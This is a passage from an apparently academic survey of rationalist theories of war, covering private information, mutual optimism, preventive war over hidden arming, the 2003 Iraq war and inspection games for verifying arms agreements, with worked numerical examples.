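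Even a moderate loss from disclosure can stop the unravelling. Suppose that each percentage point in A's estimate is worth 1 to B in a settlement, and that B loses 12 by showing the proof because A learns something useful for a war. Starting again from silence, a B with a 70 per cent chance gains 20 by proving it, so it does. The other four average 45, and a B with a 60 per cent chance gains 15, so it also offers proof. The remaining three average 40. A B with a 50 per cent chance would gain only 10, less than the 12 it would lose, so it stays silent and the process stops. If B lost 30 by showing the proof, no B would show it. Silence is then no longer good evidence of weakness, and Slantchev warns, for much the same reason, against treating the absence of a costly signal as evidence of weakness.

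Unravelling also fails if A is not sure that B has any proof to offer. Suppose B has proof only half the time and showing it is free. If B has a 50, 60 or 70 per cent chance of winning, it shows its proof if it has any. If its chance is 30 or 40 per cent, it keeps quiet, because A cannot distinguish it from a stronger B that has nothing to show. A's best estimate of a silent B's chance of winning is then about 46 per cent. A weak state can take advantage of this doubt, as Iraq may have done by leaving it unclear before 2003 whether it still had banned weapons. The same doubt hurts a strong state that cannot prove its strength. If A offers terms based on its 46 per cent estimate, a B with a 70 per cent chance of winning will refuse them and fight.

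## Whether private information is enough to cause war

The argument that hidden strength causes war depends on five assumptions, all of which critics have challenged. The first is that rational governments disagree about the odds of winning only because they know different things, and the second is that they still disagree when the fighting starts. The third is that no other way of negotiating would have kept the peace. The fourth is that military secrets are a given for governments, and the fifth is that revealing them would make war less likely.

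### Two confident governments

Harsanyi's view that rational people with the same information reach the same estimate depends on a common prior. A prior is the estimate someone would make before learning anything that other people don't know. If two governments have the same prior, only private information can make their later estimates differ.

Suppose A's army and B's army are each equally likely to be good or poor, and each government knows only the quality of its own. Armies of equal quality have even chances of winning, while a good army beats a poor one 80 per cent of the time. If both armies are good, each government puts its own chance of winning at 65 per cent, halfway between 50 and 80. The two estimates add up to 130 per cent, although neither government has made a mistake.

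The two governments would stop disagreeing if they honestly told each other their estimates and believed each other. If A announced its estimate of 65 per cent, B would realise that A's army was good, because a government with a poor army would have said 35. Both would then agree on 50. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved more generally that people with a common prior cannot hold different estimates if those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) points out that two such people can still disagree, and even know that they disagree, as long as the disagreement is not common knowledge.

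Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) uses similar reasoning against the idea that wars begin because both sides expect to gain from them. In its opening example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. The higher number wins, either player can decline the bet, and both pay a small fee if they go ahead. A 4 looks good enough to bet on, but Bob will also bet only on a 4 or more, so Alice's 4 can at best tie. Neither should therefore bet on a 4, and the same reasoning then rules out a 5. A 6 could then only tie with another 6 and lose the fee, so nobody bets on any roll.

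The two armies are in the same position if either government can insist on an even split of a stake worth 100, so that war happens only if both refuse. Suppose war costs each side 10. With a good army, A seems to gain by fighting, since war is worth 65 − 10 = 55 and the split is worth 50. But war happens only if B refuses the split too, and B will refuse only if its own army is also good. In that case A's chance of winning is 50 per cent and war is worth only 40, so both sides should take the split.

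Fey and Ramsay prove that two states cannot both prefer war to any settlement, including one that varies with their true strength. They consider all the situations in which the two states would fight. War is a public event, so when it comes both governments know that they are in one of these situations. Averaged over these situations, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement. For both to prefer war, each side's average chance of winning would have to be at least its average share plus its cost of fighting. The chances would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

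In their model, governments do not fight even if they ignore unpleasant news or overlook the significance of things that fail to happen. But the theorem always assumes that a government works out what its rival's readiness to fight implies about the rival's strength. This may be the least realistic assumption, because Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so during a crisis.

The common prior is also open to doubt, since two governments with different histories and military doctrines may start from different estimates. Fey and Ramsay accept that war can then follow, as Smith and Stam had shown with an earlier model. But private information would not be the cause of such a war, because the two governments could reveal every secret they had and still disagree.

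### Who can stop a war

The theorem assumes that war needs the consent of both sides. Fey and Ramsay chose this assumption because they think optimism on both sides cannot cause a war that one side would rather avoid.

In their 2011 reply, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar object that no state can force a settlement on a rival that prefers to fight. If A's army is good and B's is poor, war is worth 70 to A, yet the theorem's rules let B insist on the even split, which leaves A with 50. In another of their examples, neither side has private information. Each has an even chance of winning, and war would cost each a quarter of the stake, so war is worth 25 out of 100 to each. The settlement on offer gives one side 80 and the other 20, and the model does not let the second side fight, though it would do better by fighting.

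Fey and Ramsay defended their assumption by imagining a hotline between two countries about to fight. They argued that one country would always want to call with a proposal that the other would accept. Slantchev and Tarar show that if A can reopen talks every time B refuses an offer, B can never carry out its threat to fight, so A has no reason to offer it anything. The existing division then lasts forever, even when everyone knows that B would gain more by force. They conclude that a sensible model needs some point at which a refusal leads to war.

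Slantchev and Tarar also think that a crisis differs from a bet. A gambler wants to look weak when holding a strong hand, and gains nothing by seeming keen to play a weak one. In a crisis, a weak state gains by seeming ready to fight. Its rival therefore cannot easily take readiness to fight as a sign of strength, and the chain of inferences that stops Alice and Bob from betting fails.

In their own account, optimism causes war by leading A to gamble on a large demand. They call A optimistic if it thinks B is probably weak, and B optimistic if it knows it is strong. In their model, war happens if and only if both are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay reply that A is no longer optimistic when the war begins, because it has learned from B's refusal that B is strong. A would now like to settle but has no chance to do so.

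Slantchev and Tarar show that this depends on there being only two types. Suppose war over a prize worth 100 costs each side 10, and B's chance of winning is 25, 50 or 75 per cent. A thinks these three types have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. They would accept no less than 15, 40 and 65 respectively, and A does best by offering 15. If B refuses and A unexpectedly gets one more chance, A will think B is probably the middle type. Its best offer is then 40. Only 65 would guarantee peace, but A is still optimistic enough to risk war.

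This disagreement is partly about what counts as "mutual optimism". When A demanded 90 and a strong B refused, A needed at least 34 and B at least 50. By their own estimates, both would have accepted some deal, and they fought because A asked for too much. Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay do not, because A would have preferred to settle once B refused. In a companion paper, *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay argue that when either state can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

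Slantchev and Tarar make the stronger argument about how wars start, since a state that is about to be attacked usually cannot choose peace on its own terms. But the theorem rules out the simplest version of Blainey's story, in which both governments see that the other is ready to fight, both could still settle, and both prefer war. Differing estimates cause a war between rational states only if they lead one of them to do something risky, such as making a large demand or sending a dangerous signal.

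### Looking for a better procedure

A's gamble might still result from the model's assumption that A makes a single demand and cannot change it. Fey and Ramsay's study of crisis bargaining, described earlier, avoids this problem because it covers every possible negotiating procedure. Unlike in their theorem about optimism, either state can also start a war alone.

Fey and Ramsay rely on a result from economics called the revelation principle. Any negotiation, however complicated, leads to some outcome for each combination of types. A referee who knew how every type would behave could instead ask each state privately which type it was and announce the outcome that the negotiation would have produced. No state would gain by lying, because a lie would only give it the result of behaving like another type, which it could have done in the negotiation and chose not to do. To prove that no procedure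 can keep the peace, Fey and Ramsay therefore only have to prove that no such referee can.

As in the earlier example with two types of B, a referee who never lets war happen must give every type the same amount on average. So a more determined state can do better than a less determined one only if there is some risk of war, and the same is true of a stronger state and a weaker one.

Peace is therefore possible only if both states would accept a share that satisfies even their strongest types. When strength is hidden, this requires that

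cA + cB ≥ PA − PB.

PA is the average chance that the strongest type of A wins against the possible types of B. PB is the average chance that the possible types of A win against the strongest type of B. Some procedure can guarantee peace if the two sides' total cost of war, as a share of the value of what they are disputing, is at least PA − PB. If the cost is lower, no procedure can.

Fey and Ramsay apply this to Reed's model, in which only B knows A's chance of winning and A makes a single demand. Suppose A's chance is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 70 per cent. PA is then 50 and PB is 30, so some procedure can guarantee peace if the two sides' costs add up to at least 20. With a single demand, A avoids all risk of war only if the costs add up to at least 40.

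Even when a procedure could keep the peace, one side may not want to use it. If war costs each side 15, an arbitrator could keep the peace by giving A any share from 35 to 45. Without the arbitrator, A demands 55 and war follows a quarter of the time. But A has little reason to call in the arbitrator, because demanding 55 gives it 46.25 on average, and the arbitrator could give it at most 45.

Fey and Ramsay's results also hold if fighting is one stage of a longer negotiation that ends in a settlement. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) adds domestic politics to the analysis through political bias and audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down. It distinguishes disputes that some peaceful procedure could settle at some level of audience costs from disputes that no peaceful procedure could settle at any level.

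### Secrets that governments create

All these models take a state's strength as given. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) instead let states secretly choose how much to arm. They argue that a state may arm unpredictably so that its rival is unsure of its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

The example of the strong and the weak B shows why. Suppose B starts weak and can secretly become strong by spending 10. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would demand 90 and leave B with 10. B would then do better to arm and fight, for a net 40. If A were sure that B had armed, it would demand only 50, and B would do better not to arm. So neither choice lasts if A can predict it. In equilibrium, B arms half the time and A demands 90 a quarter of the time. War breaks out when both happen, which is one time in eight.

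If A could see B's forces, B would arm openly, A would leave B 50, and there would be no war. But A would still get 50 on average and B 40, so in this example neither state has a reason to pay for inspections that would remove the risk of war. Models of secret weapons programmes, in which A may attack because it suspects that B is arming, build on the same idea.

### When learning more leads to war

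Information can also cause a war that would not have happened if the two sides had known less. Suppose that A and B must divide something worth 100 this year and again next year, and that a war now would settle both divisions. A has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and each side would suffer losses worth 20, so A expects 120 from fighting.

Neither state knows whether B's army will improve by next year. If it improves, A's chance of winning will fall to 20 per cent, and because war would still cost A 20, B will be able to leave A nothing. If it does not improve, A can count on 50. The two outcomes are equally likely, so A expects 25 next year, and a share of 95 this year is enough to keep it from attacking. B accepts this because it expects 80 over the two years from peace and only 40 from war.

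If both states learn that B's army will improve, A expects to get nothing next year, and even all of this year's 100 is less than the 120 it expects from war. B cannot make up the difference by promising to be generous later, because it will have no reason to keep the promise. A therefore attacks, although neither side is hiding anything. Finding out the truth raises the risk of war from zero, when both were ignorant, to one half.

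Wolford, Reiter and Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, study models with both private information and a commitment problem, and find that learning that a rival is strong can lead to war in this way. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, doubts that commitment problems alone start many wars. He argues that every war ends somehow, and that states that could foresee the final settlement would do better to accept it at the beginning. If no settlement could solve the problem, the war would last until one side was exhausted, and that prospect should make both sides more willing to bargain. His argument is weaker if fighting itself removes the problem. In the example, if A wins, it no longer has to worry about B's army, which no treaty could achieve.

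A gap in knowledge is not always worse for peace than equal ignorance. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models two parties who begin equally well informed. Giving one of them better information at first makes peace more likely, but if one already knows more than the other, a further improvement can make peace less likely. How much revealing a secret helps therefore depends on what each side already knows.

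### Why single wars are hard to predict

Even if private information causes wars, knowing this may not help anyone predict them. In "War Is in the Error Term," Gartzke argues that anything both governments know about their strength or resolve just changes the terms on which they settle. Only something that at least one of them does not know can cause a war, and outside observers usually do not know it either. The error term is the variation that a statistical model's measured causes leave unexplained. Gartzke compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

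The comparison exaggerates. Gartzke bases it on the 100-dollar game, except that A knows only that B's cost lies between zero and some limit no higher than 50 dollars. He assumes that A demands the most that a B with average cost would accept, which makes war about as likely as peace. A would do better to demand less. If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 dollars, the formula Fearon used puts A's best demand at 65 dollars, compared with 75 under Gartzke's rule, and the chance of war at A's best demand is 30 per cent. If B's cost cannot exceed 20 dollars, A's best demand is 50 dollars, which carries no risk of war.

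The probability of war changes with the cost of war and with how much A does not know. Researchers can look for these changes across many crises, even though the outcome of a single crisis may be as hard to predict as a coin toss. Gartzke accepts that such studies can identify states that are unlikely to fight, and that someone with access to both governments' secrets might predict a war. He thinks signalling theories are the most promising statistical approach because they predict that states able to communicate credibly will fight less often.

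### What the tests measure

Testing the theory requires measuring something that governments tried to hide. Reed used the observable balance of power between two states as a proxy for how much each might not know about the other.

The balance of strength could matter because the same hidden strength changes a state's chance of winning more when the rivals look evenly matched. Suppose that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength, and that state B may secretly be twice as strong as it looks. If A and B look equal, B's hidden strength would lower A's chance from 50 to 33 per cent. If A looks ten times stronger, its chance would fall only from 91 to 83 per cent, about half as much.

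Reed's finding that evenly matched states fight more is what the private information theory predicts, but it does little to separate that theory from other explanations, because an even balance of power does not show that either state has private information. The result of a war between equals is hard to predict even when both governments have all the available information, so shared uncertainty is also greatest between equals. Evenly matched pairs may also include many in which one state is overtaking the other, and a commitment problem could make those pairs more likely to fight.

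Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, link reconnaissance satellites, which reduce what states can hide, with fewer serious disputes between states. Satellites can show where ships and troops are, but they reveal much less about how well the troops would fight. Satellites also make surprise attacks harder, which could prevent disputes without changing anyone's opinion of who would win a long war.

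Satellite pictures can also help a third country keep the peace. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* cites the American official Robert Gates's mission to India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. Gates told both governments that a war would hurt them, and promised to use American spy satellites to check whether each was keeping its word and to share the results. His mission combined information with reassurance about future behaviour, so its success does not show which mattered more.

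Secret alliances come closer to private information about strength, because a government with a secret ally knows something its rival does not about what it could achieve by fighting. Bas and Schub (2016), in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, use such alliances to test whether private grounds for confidence lead to conflict, and conclude that they do. But governments that already expect trouble have the most reason to look for allies, so the danger of war may explain the secret alliance. An alliance is also a poor measure of the quality of a state's own army, which mattered so much to Russia's misjudgement of Japan. Researchers can count only the secret alliances that later came to light.

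In laboratory experiments, such as those in Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017), the experimenter decides who knows what, so researchers do not have to work it out afterward. A laboratory game can show whether people with private information behave as the models predict. But if the experimenter also tells the players the odds, they start with a common prior, which real governments may lack. The game cannot show how often two governments have started with the same view of the odds while only one of them knew a secret.

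## Hidden arming and preventive war

A state can hide what it is building as well as how strong it already is. A rival that believes the hidden work will shift the balance of power between them may go to war before the work is finished. Scholars call this a preventive war.

It isn't obvious why rational states would fight a preventive war. The rising state does not want a war while it is weak, so Fearon asks what stops it from offering concessions, now and in the future, that would make its rival prefer peace. He also asks why the declining state should fear a later attack, when war will still be costly and some settlement will still suit both sides better. His answer is the commitment problem. Like A in the earlier example of B's improving army, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger.

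### A promise that a rising state cannot make

Suppose A and B divide something worth 100 every year for ten years. If they fight today, A has an 80 per cent chance of winning. From next year B will have a new weapon, and A's chance will fall to 30 per cent. A war settles the division for the remaining years and reduces each side's payoff by 10 a year.

If A fights now, it expects 80 − 10 = 70 a year, or 700 in total. If it waits, B will expect 70 − 10 = 60 a year from a war, so A will be able to keep no more than 40. Even if B gives up the whole 100 this year, A ends up with 100 + 9 × 40 = 460, so A attacks. Both states would have preferred a lasting peace in which A got 75 a year and B got 25, but B cannot commit itself to those terms.

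If the new weapon only lowered A's chance of winning to 65 per cent, A could keep as much as 75 a year from next year on. That is more than it expects from fighting, so there would be no war. In general, let p be A's chance of winning now and p′ its chance after the shift. War now gives A p − cA a year, and peace after the shift gives it at most p′ + cB. When the future is long, one year's concessions hardly matter, and A attacks if

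p − p′ > cA + cB.

For preventive war to occur, the shift must be larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If the shift may not happen, A multiplies its size by its probability. In the example the costs add up to 20 points, so an even chance of a 50-point shift is enough for war, but a one in three chance is not.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several apparently different causes of war to large and rapid shifts in power. If A's chance of winning fell by 5 points a year instead of 50 at once, A could keep the whole 100 for the first four years and expect 820 over the ten years. B would accept getting nothing at first because its bargaining position would improve each year it waited.

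In this example, neither state hides anything and both can predict exactly what the weapon will do, but real governments have to guess. *Peaceful Uncertainty* studies states that estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It concludes that commitment problems still cause war, but less often than in models where states foresee these shifts perfectly.

### When the rival may not see the programme

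Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government chooses. A rival can therefore try to deter the shift by threatening to attack any government that attempts it. Most earlier work on preventive war treated the shift as the result of economic growth, which a government cannot easily be frightened into giving up.

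In this model, state B moves first and decides whether to pay for a weapons programme. State A may then see a sign of the programme before deciding whether to attack or keep bargaining. If A does not attack and B has been building weapons, B becomes stronger and can demand better terms.

The earlier numbers illustrate this if we count only each side's average yearly payoff. A now keeps 90 and leaves B 10, which is what B could get by fighting. If B builds the weapon, A will have to leave B 60. War before B has the weapon is worth 70 to A and 10 to B. Suppose the programme reduces B's payoff by the equivalent of 20 a year.

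If A can always see a programme, it will attack one, because attacking gives it 70 and not attacking gives it 40. B would then have given up 20 to build the programme and received 10 from the war. So B doesn't build, A has no reason to attack, and they remain at peace, even though the shift in power would have been large and sudden enough to cause a war.

Now suppose A detects only one programme in three but never has a false alarm. If A attacked only after detecting a programme, B would get −10 from building a third of the time and 60 − 20 = 40 otherwise. That averages about 23, more than the 10 it would get by not building, so B would build. But A would expect this and attack without waiting to detect a programme, and B would then have no reason to build.

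As in Meirowitz and Sartori's account of secret arming, neither state can be predictable in equilibrium. B builds half the time. When A sees no sign of building, it puts the chance that B is building at 40 per cent. Attacking and waiting are then equally good for A, and it attacks 40 per cent of the time. War happens in half of all cases, and in two out of every five of those wars B had no programme.

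A is mistaken in those wars even though it has reasoned correctly from what it can see, and a denial from B would give it no information. Better monitoring would help both A and the honest B. If A detected at least 60 per cent of programmes, B would not build, and A could safely wait for evidence.

Debs and Monteiro also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. In the example, halving A's cost of war makes A more willing to attack on suspicion, so B builds less often, about 39 per cent of the time. When A sees no sign of a programme, it still attacks as often as before, because B would otherwise be tempted to build. Slightly more than half of wars are now against a B with no programme.

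The result depends on B having something to lose. If the programme were free, B would get 10 if attacked, the same as in peace, so the threat of attack would not deter it. In reality, B might have more to lose, because governments defeated in preventive wars often fall.

### Watching a rival get closer

In Debs and Monteiro's model, B decides once whether to build, and A has one chance to attack. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, spread both out over time. B must complete two stages of work to get a nuclear weapon, and the time each takes depends partly on luck. In every period A either gets a correct report of B's stage or gets no report, and everyone knows at once if B gets the weapon.

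Bas and Coe first model the case in which the two states have no agreement. A tolerates a programme it knows is in the first stage, because a bomb is still far off and war is expensive. If the shift in power would be large enough, A attacks as soon as it learns that B has reached the second stage. If A learns nothing, its decision depends on how long it has gone without information.

Suppose that each stage takes B four years on average, that B is equally likely to succeed at any moment, and that A last knew B to be in the first stage. After one year without news, A should think there is a 20 per cent chance that B has reached the second stage. The chance rises to a third after two years, a half after four and three quarters after twelve. At some point the risk of waiting becomes too great, and A attacks without evidence that B has advanced. If B is still in the first stage, Bas and Coe call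 this a mistaken war.

On these figures, a programme in the first stage is on average seven years from a bomb, and one in the second stage is four years away. After four years without news, A's best estimate is five and a half years, which is wrong whichever stage B is in. If A then learns that B is still in the first stage, the estimate goes back to seven and the danger passes. Crises over a nuclear programme can therefore start and end without any change in the programme.

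Suspicion can stop growing. If B had a one in five chance each year of mastering the first stage, and then an even chance each year of mastering the second, A's suspicion that B had reached the second stage would never rise above 25 per cent. If B had reached it, B would probably have a bomb by now, so the absence of one reassures A.

A attacks sooner if the bomb would shift power more or if war would cost less, and mistaken wars then become more common. A also generally attacks sooner if the work becomes much easier for B. In the model, a state that can build a bomb faster is often less likely to end up with one, because its rival allows it so much less time. Bas and Coe assume that A knows how hard each stage is and is unsure only which one B has reached. A real government can be wrong about both, and the model implies that it will attack too early if it overestimates how fast its rival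 works.

Better intelligence reduces the number of mistaken wars, but it can also help the state being watched get the bomb. In the case with a one in four chance at each stage, suppose A is so nervous that it attacks after a single year without news. If A never gets any news, B gets a bomb about 6 per cent of the time and 75 per cent of cases end in a mistaken war. If A gets news half the time, mistaken wars fall to 60 per cent, but B's chance of a bomb rises to 10 per cent, because every report that B is still in the first stage gives B another year. If A is patient and attacks only on evidence, better intelligence lowers B's chances, because its main effect is to expose B in the second stage.

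To test the theory, Bas and Coe compared 22 episodes of nuclear development with intelligence estimates from the time. They counted a programme as nearing success when the earliest likely date for a weapon was four years away or less. They report that a programme's progress and the estimates of it explain how most of these episodes went, contrary to earlier studies. The test relies largely on American estimates, even where the likely attacker was another country. For some recent cases, Bas and Coe had to infer from incomplete sources that a government had seriously considered attacking, though they say the result holds without these inferences.

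An agreement might prevent both the bomb and the war. In a follow-up article, Bas and Coe find that a deal is possible only if the alternative is costly conflict, and that it is most likely when a programme is rudimentary or close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early offer and keep building to get better terms.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 is the obvious test, because it was a preventive war against a state that turned out not to have the suspected weapons. Debs and Monteiro took their title from an answer that Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, gave in 2002 to a question about evidence against Iraq.

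After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any work on nuclear weapons, with economic sanctions to stay in place until it did. Inspectors soon found a nuclear programme much larger than foreign intelligence services had suspected. Bas and Coe accept the common view that Iraq would have got the bomb if the war had not interrupted it. The American government learned from the discovery that it could miss a large programme, which in Debs and Monteiro's model means a low chance of seeing a sign of arming.

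Iraq then made it very hard to prove that it had disarmed. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons, with no inspectors present and few records, and it admitted this the following year. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then acknowledged, after years of denial, that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Inspectors now had a fuller picture of the programmes, but they also knew that Iraq's earlier declarations had been false.

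The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In Bas and Coe's model, suspicion grows during gaps in information like this one. They do not count the strikes as preventive, because the nuclear sites hit were inactive and under inspectors' seals, and the strikes were meant to punish Iraq for not complying. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iraq could build a nuclear weapon within a year if it obtained the explosive material abroad, but otherwise probably not before 2007 to 2009.

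Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under the threat of war. By early March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, the chief inspector for other weapons, had found no stockpiles but many gaps in Iraq's accounts, and said he needed months more. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to search the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also judged that Saddam wanted to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended.

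One possible reason Iraq did not do more to show that it had no banned weapons is that it wanted Iran, which it had fought from 1980 to 1988, to think Iraq might still be dangerous. Saddam told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react to his keeping inspectors out. On this account, Iraq could not reassure the United States without emboldening Iran. The evidence is thin, because Saddam was a prisoner explaining a disastrous decision after the fact, and his government had always insisted in public that it had no banned weapons.

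Coe and Vaynman argue instead that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam, not because it had weapons to hide. In their view, inspections intrusive enough to reassure the United States would have endangered the Iraqi government. The fear was reasonable. In 1998 the United States made the removal of Saddam's government its official policy, and the next year American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

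Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the Iraqi programme, doubts that the ambiguity was a deliberate policy. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), which draws on Iraqi records, she argues that Iraq's earlier cheating left it unable to prove that it had disarmed by the time it badly needed to be believed. Revealing more about its past would prove that it had lied and give its enemies a reason to keep the sanctions, but revealing less would leave gaps in its story. Saddam's government also had trouble making its own officials cooperate, since people who had spent years hiding documents feared the consequences of producing them.

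Her account fits the records of Iraqi behaviour better than the idea that Iraq was bluffing Iran, because a bluffing government would have had less reason to destroy its weapons secretly and then argue for years over the paperwork. Her account is also compatible with Coe and Vaynman's, since officials who could not reconstruct what had happened to the old weapons might still have had good reasons to keep inspectors away from the president's bodyguards. The Iranian motive matters less in both accounts, and may explain some of Saddam's reluctance but not most of the confusion.

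Even if inspectors found nothing, they could not be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons, because they were looking for small quantities in a large country whose government had deceived them before. Iraq's cooperation in 2003 also depended on the army at its border. The United States did not want to keep the army there indefinitely and had no assurance that Iraq would still cooperate once the troops left. The United States had also given Iraq little reason to cooperate earlier. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

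David Lake, in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010), accepts that both hidden information and commitment problems were present but argues that they do not explain the Iraq War well enough. He argues that the usual model of two unified, rational states leaves out other audiences such as Iran, the influence of groups at home and the cost of governing a defeated country. His most serious objection concerns how both leaderships handled evidence. He thinks American officials did not look hard for information that might have changed their minds, and that Saddam misjudged how determined they were. Lake also replied to Debs and Monteiro's explanation of the war on the blog *The Duck of Minerva*, a day after their post appeared there.

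The timing of the invasion supports Lake. In Bas and Coe's model, better monitoring generally makes a state more willing to wait, because reassuring news is more likely to arrive. The United States attacked when inspectors had just regained access to Iraq and had begun to report finding nothing. A defender of the rational account can answer that the access was temporary and that the Americans expected inspectors to miss things. That is plausible for December 2002 but less so for March 2003, by which time several specific American claims about Iraq's nuclear work had failed under inspection. The rational account also requires the shift in power to be large enough relative to the cost of fighting, and an honest estimate of the cost of the occupation might have shown that it was not.

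### What secrecy adds to the commitment problem

An inability to commit is enough to cause a war if the coming shift in power is large, sudden and impossible to stop. If the shift comes from a programme that a government chooses to pursue, secrecy also matters. The table applies Debs and Monteiro's reasoning to the numbers above, in which A notices one hidden programme in three.

| | B cannot promise to forgo the gains from a new weapon | B can make a binding promise |
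|---|---|---|
| A sees every programme | B does not build, and there is no war | No war |
| A misses two programmes in three | B builds half the time, and war follows half the time | No war |

The war happens only if B cannot bind itself to limit its demands and A cannot see every programme. If B could bind itself never to demand more than 10 a year, the weapon would be worth nothing to it in bargaining, and A would not need to know whether B was building one. B's inability to bind itself would do no harm if A could see every programme, because B would know that A had time to attack. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the war each condition caused.

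For Iraq, this means a correct count of its weapons in 2003 would not have been enough to prevent the war. The Americans also feared that Saddam would rearm once outside pressure eased, and the Iraq Survey Group later thought he wanted to. The Americans would have needed some assurance that they could detect a new programme in time to act. They could then have left him in power despite his intentions and relied on deterrence, as they did with other hostile governments.

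In Bas and Coe's model, neither A nor B can predict when B's scientists will succeed, so A cannot learn this through inspections. Inspections can show A which stage B has reached, and knowing that would prevent a mistaken war. B knows its own stage, but this gives it little advantage, since without a deal it keeps building at either stage. If B is still in the first stage, however, it cannot prove this by talking.

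Coe and Vaynman think hidden arming is easier to deal with than hidden strength or resolve, because a government can open a laboratory or factory to inspectors. They criticise most models of secret arming for leaving out this possibility.

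## Arms agreements when cheating can be hidden

Inspectors who visit a shipyard can see whether it is building a banned warship, but they learn much less about how soon it could start building one. A state that has signed an arms agreement can hide both its compliance (what it is doing now) and its latent capability (how fast it could break out if it chose to).

A government nearly always knows whether it is keeping an agreement, so its compliance is private information. It may know much less about its latent capability. A state that has never built the banned weapon can only estimate its own breakout time, and its rival's estimate may be almost as good. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of technologies with both military and civilian uses, quotes a 1968 US State Department warning that the countries with the most developed civilian nuclear programmes would be nearest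 to a bomb. Anyone could identify those countries, even if nobody knew how many months each would need to build one.

### The inspection game

Theorists usually start with compliance. The review *Inspection Games in Arms Control* defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether a party is meeting a legal obligation, such as a treaty, that it may want to break.

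Let g be what B gains by cheating if A never finds out, and let L be what B loses if A catches it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If A catches a breach with probability d, cheating gains B (1 − d)g − dL on average. B therefore complies if

d ≥ g / (g + L).

In the earlier example of a hidden weapons programme, B received 10 a year if it did not build, 40 if it built and A noticed nothing, and −10 if A caught it and attacked. Cheating would raise B's payoff by 30 if A missed it and lower it by 20 if A caught it. To deter B, A had to catch 60 per cent of programmes (30/50), but it caught only one in three.

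An agreement makes deterrence easier because it gives B something to lose. Suppose A lets B have 25 a year for as long as A sees no sign of a programme. B now gains only 15 by building in secret and loses 35 if caught, so A needs to catch only 30 per cent of programmes to deter it. B complies, and A keeps 75 a year instead of the 70 it would get from a war, even though it is no better at detecting programmes than before. A cannot raise B's share above 30, because A would then do better by attacking. The reward for complying therefore cannot exceed what the two states save by avoiding war and arming.

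A has to watch B more closely when B has latent capability. If B already has suitable factories, an arms programme might cost it 10 a year instead of 20, which makes cheating more tempting whatever share B receives.

| B's yearly share under the agreement | Detection needed if a programme costs B 20 | Detection needed if a programme costs B 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 20 | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
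| 30 | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |

Now suppose A gives B 30 and thinks the two costs equally likely. If B knows its own cost, A must catch 40 per cent of programmes to be sure of deterring it. If B does not know its cost either, it will act on the average of 15, and catching 30 per cent is enough, at least until B quietly finds out more. Private knowledge of latent capability therefore makes the agreement harder to police, but the uncertainty defeats the agreement only if A cannot monitor closely enough to deter the more dangerous type of B. If A can, it does not need to know which type it faces.

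Weissenberger's *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (1991) separates the same two kinds of ignorance. In the basic version, both sides know each other's payoffs and the chances of detection, and only the evidence is unreliable. A harder version adds doubt about the other side's payoffs. Real negotiators usually know less than either version assumes. Nelson's *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2018) argues that they rarely have trustworthy probabilities and tend to fall back on worst-case thinking. In the example, they would insist on 40 per cent detection even if they had good reason to think the cheap programme very unlikely.

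### Catching a breach in time

The chance of detection in these examples has to mean the chance of finding a breach while a response can still work. Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance each month of noticing an ongoing breach. With a response window of nine months, as in the earlier example, they have a 61 per cent chance of finding it in time. If B could break out six months sooner, the window would shrink to three months and the chance would fall to 27 per cent. To get back to 61 per cent, the inspectors would need a 27 per cent chance of noticing the breach each month.

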